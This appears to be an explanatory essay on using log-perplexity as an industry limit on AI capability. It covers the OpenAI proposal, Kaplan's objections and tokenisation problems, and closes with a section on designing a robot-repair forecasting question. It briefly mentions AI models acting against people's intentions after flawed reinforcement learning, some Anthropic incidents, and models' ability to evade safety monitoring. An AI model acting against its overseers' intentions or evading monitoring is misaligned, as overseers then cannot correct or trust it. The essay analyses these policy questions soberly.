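Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is 0.77. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

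Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

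A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the same case in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The terms of Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 bet had settled the equivalent questions.

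Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the measure an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

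| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed the same weakness over a longer period. OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models learned to solve olympiad problems in that time.

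In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this effect for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

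Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily make the score look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company might have a good reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and it would be hard to say whether the resulting change in its score was cheating.

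Finally, Kaplan thought a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to make models act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning exercises to some of its recent incidents. Companies would have less reason to shift towards reinforcement learning if they only had to report a measure than if it limited what they could build.

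The scores that companies publish are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models assign a passage the same total log probability of −12, the one that divides it into 12 tokens scores 1.0 and the one that divides it into 15 scores 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily provide a shared test. They support the proposal despite its faults, as long as a reasonable third party decides whether companies have kept to it.

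Even if scores were perfectly comparable, it would still be unclear what a given score means for a model's abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. A chess rating can be used to predict how often one player will beat another, but nobody has yet shown how to predict from a perplexity score which new tasks a model will be able to do.

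Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people want to know, but harder to define. For example, someone has to choose the benchmarks for a capability index, and developers can train for them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that how much of the work of building new models is done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the models' performance.

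### Rewriting a goal from 2002

Raj Reddy's problem of repairing a robot after watching a person do it is still open, so people can fix a standard for it before anyone knows the result. As stated, the goal invites argument, because it does not say how difficult the repair should be or how often the machine should succeed. Here is a version that almost anyone could judge:

*Before 1 January 2035, will a robot watch one video of a person replacing a worn washer in a kitchen tap, then do the same job on at least 16 out of 20 taps, taking no more than 30 minutes for each and with no human help?*

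A tap is simpler than a robot, so this is an easier task than Reddy's. Whether a robot passes also depends partly on luck. If the attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has only a 63 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 16 of 20, though one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance. Still, two judges watching the same 20 attempts should agree on the result.

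The bigger problem is that a company could train a robot on 10,000 taps and then show it the video as a formality. The robot would pass without having learned anything by watching. When a task is described more precisely, builders know better what to prepare for and can more easily succeed without the ability the task was meant to reveal. The vague version is safer from this kind of preparation because builders can't train for a repair that hasn't been named, but judges would find it almost impossible to settle whether a robot had passed.

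A better question would specify the procedure exactly but keep the repairs secret. An independent organiser would choose 20 different household repairs after the builders had handed over two identical robots. One robot would watch a video before each repair and the other would not. To pass, the robot with the videos would have to complete at least 16 repairs, and the other could complete no more than 8. The difference between them would be evidence of learning by watching. Kapor and Kurzweil similarly fixed the length of the interviews and the method of voting but let the judges ask anything.

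This version costs more to run and gives people more to argue about, such as whether the organiser chose typical repairs. Robots could also fail it by being too good. If both already knew how to do all 20 repairs, they would exceed the limit of 8, much as Feigenbaum's ultraintelligent computer would fail his test. The organiser could reduce this risk by including newly designed devices that no robot or person had repaired before.
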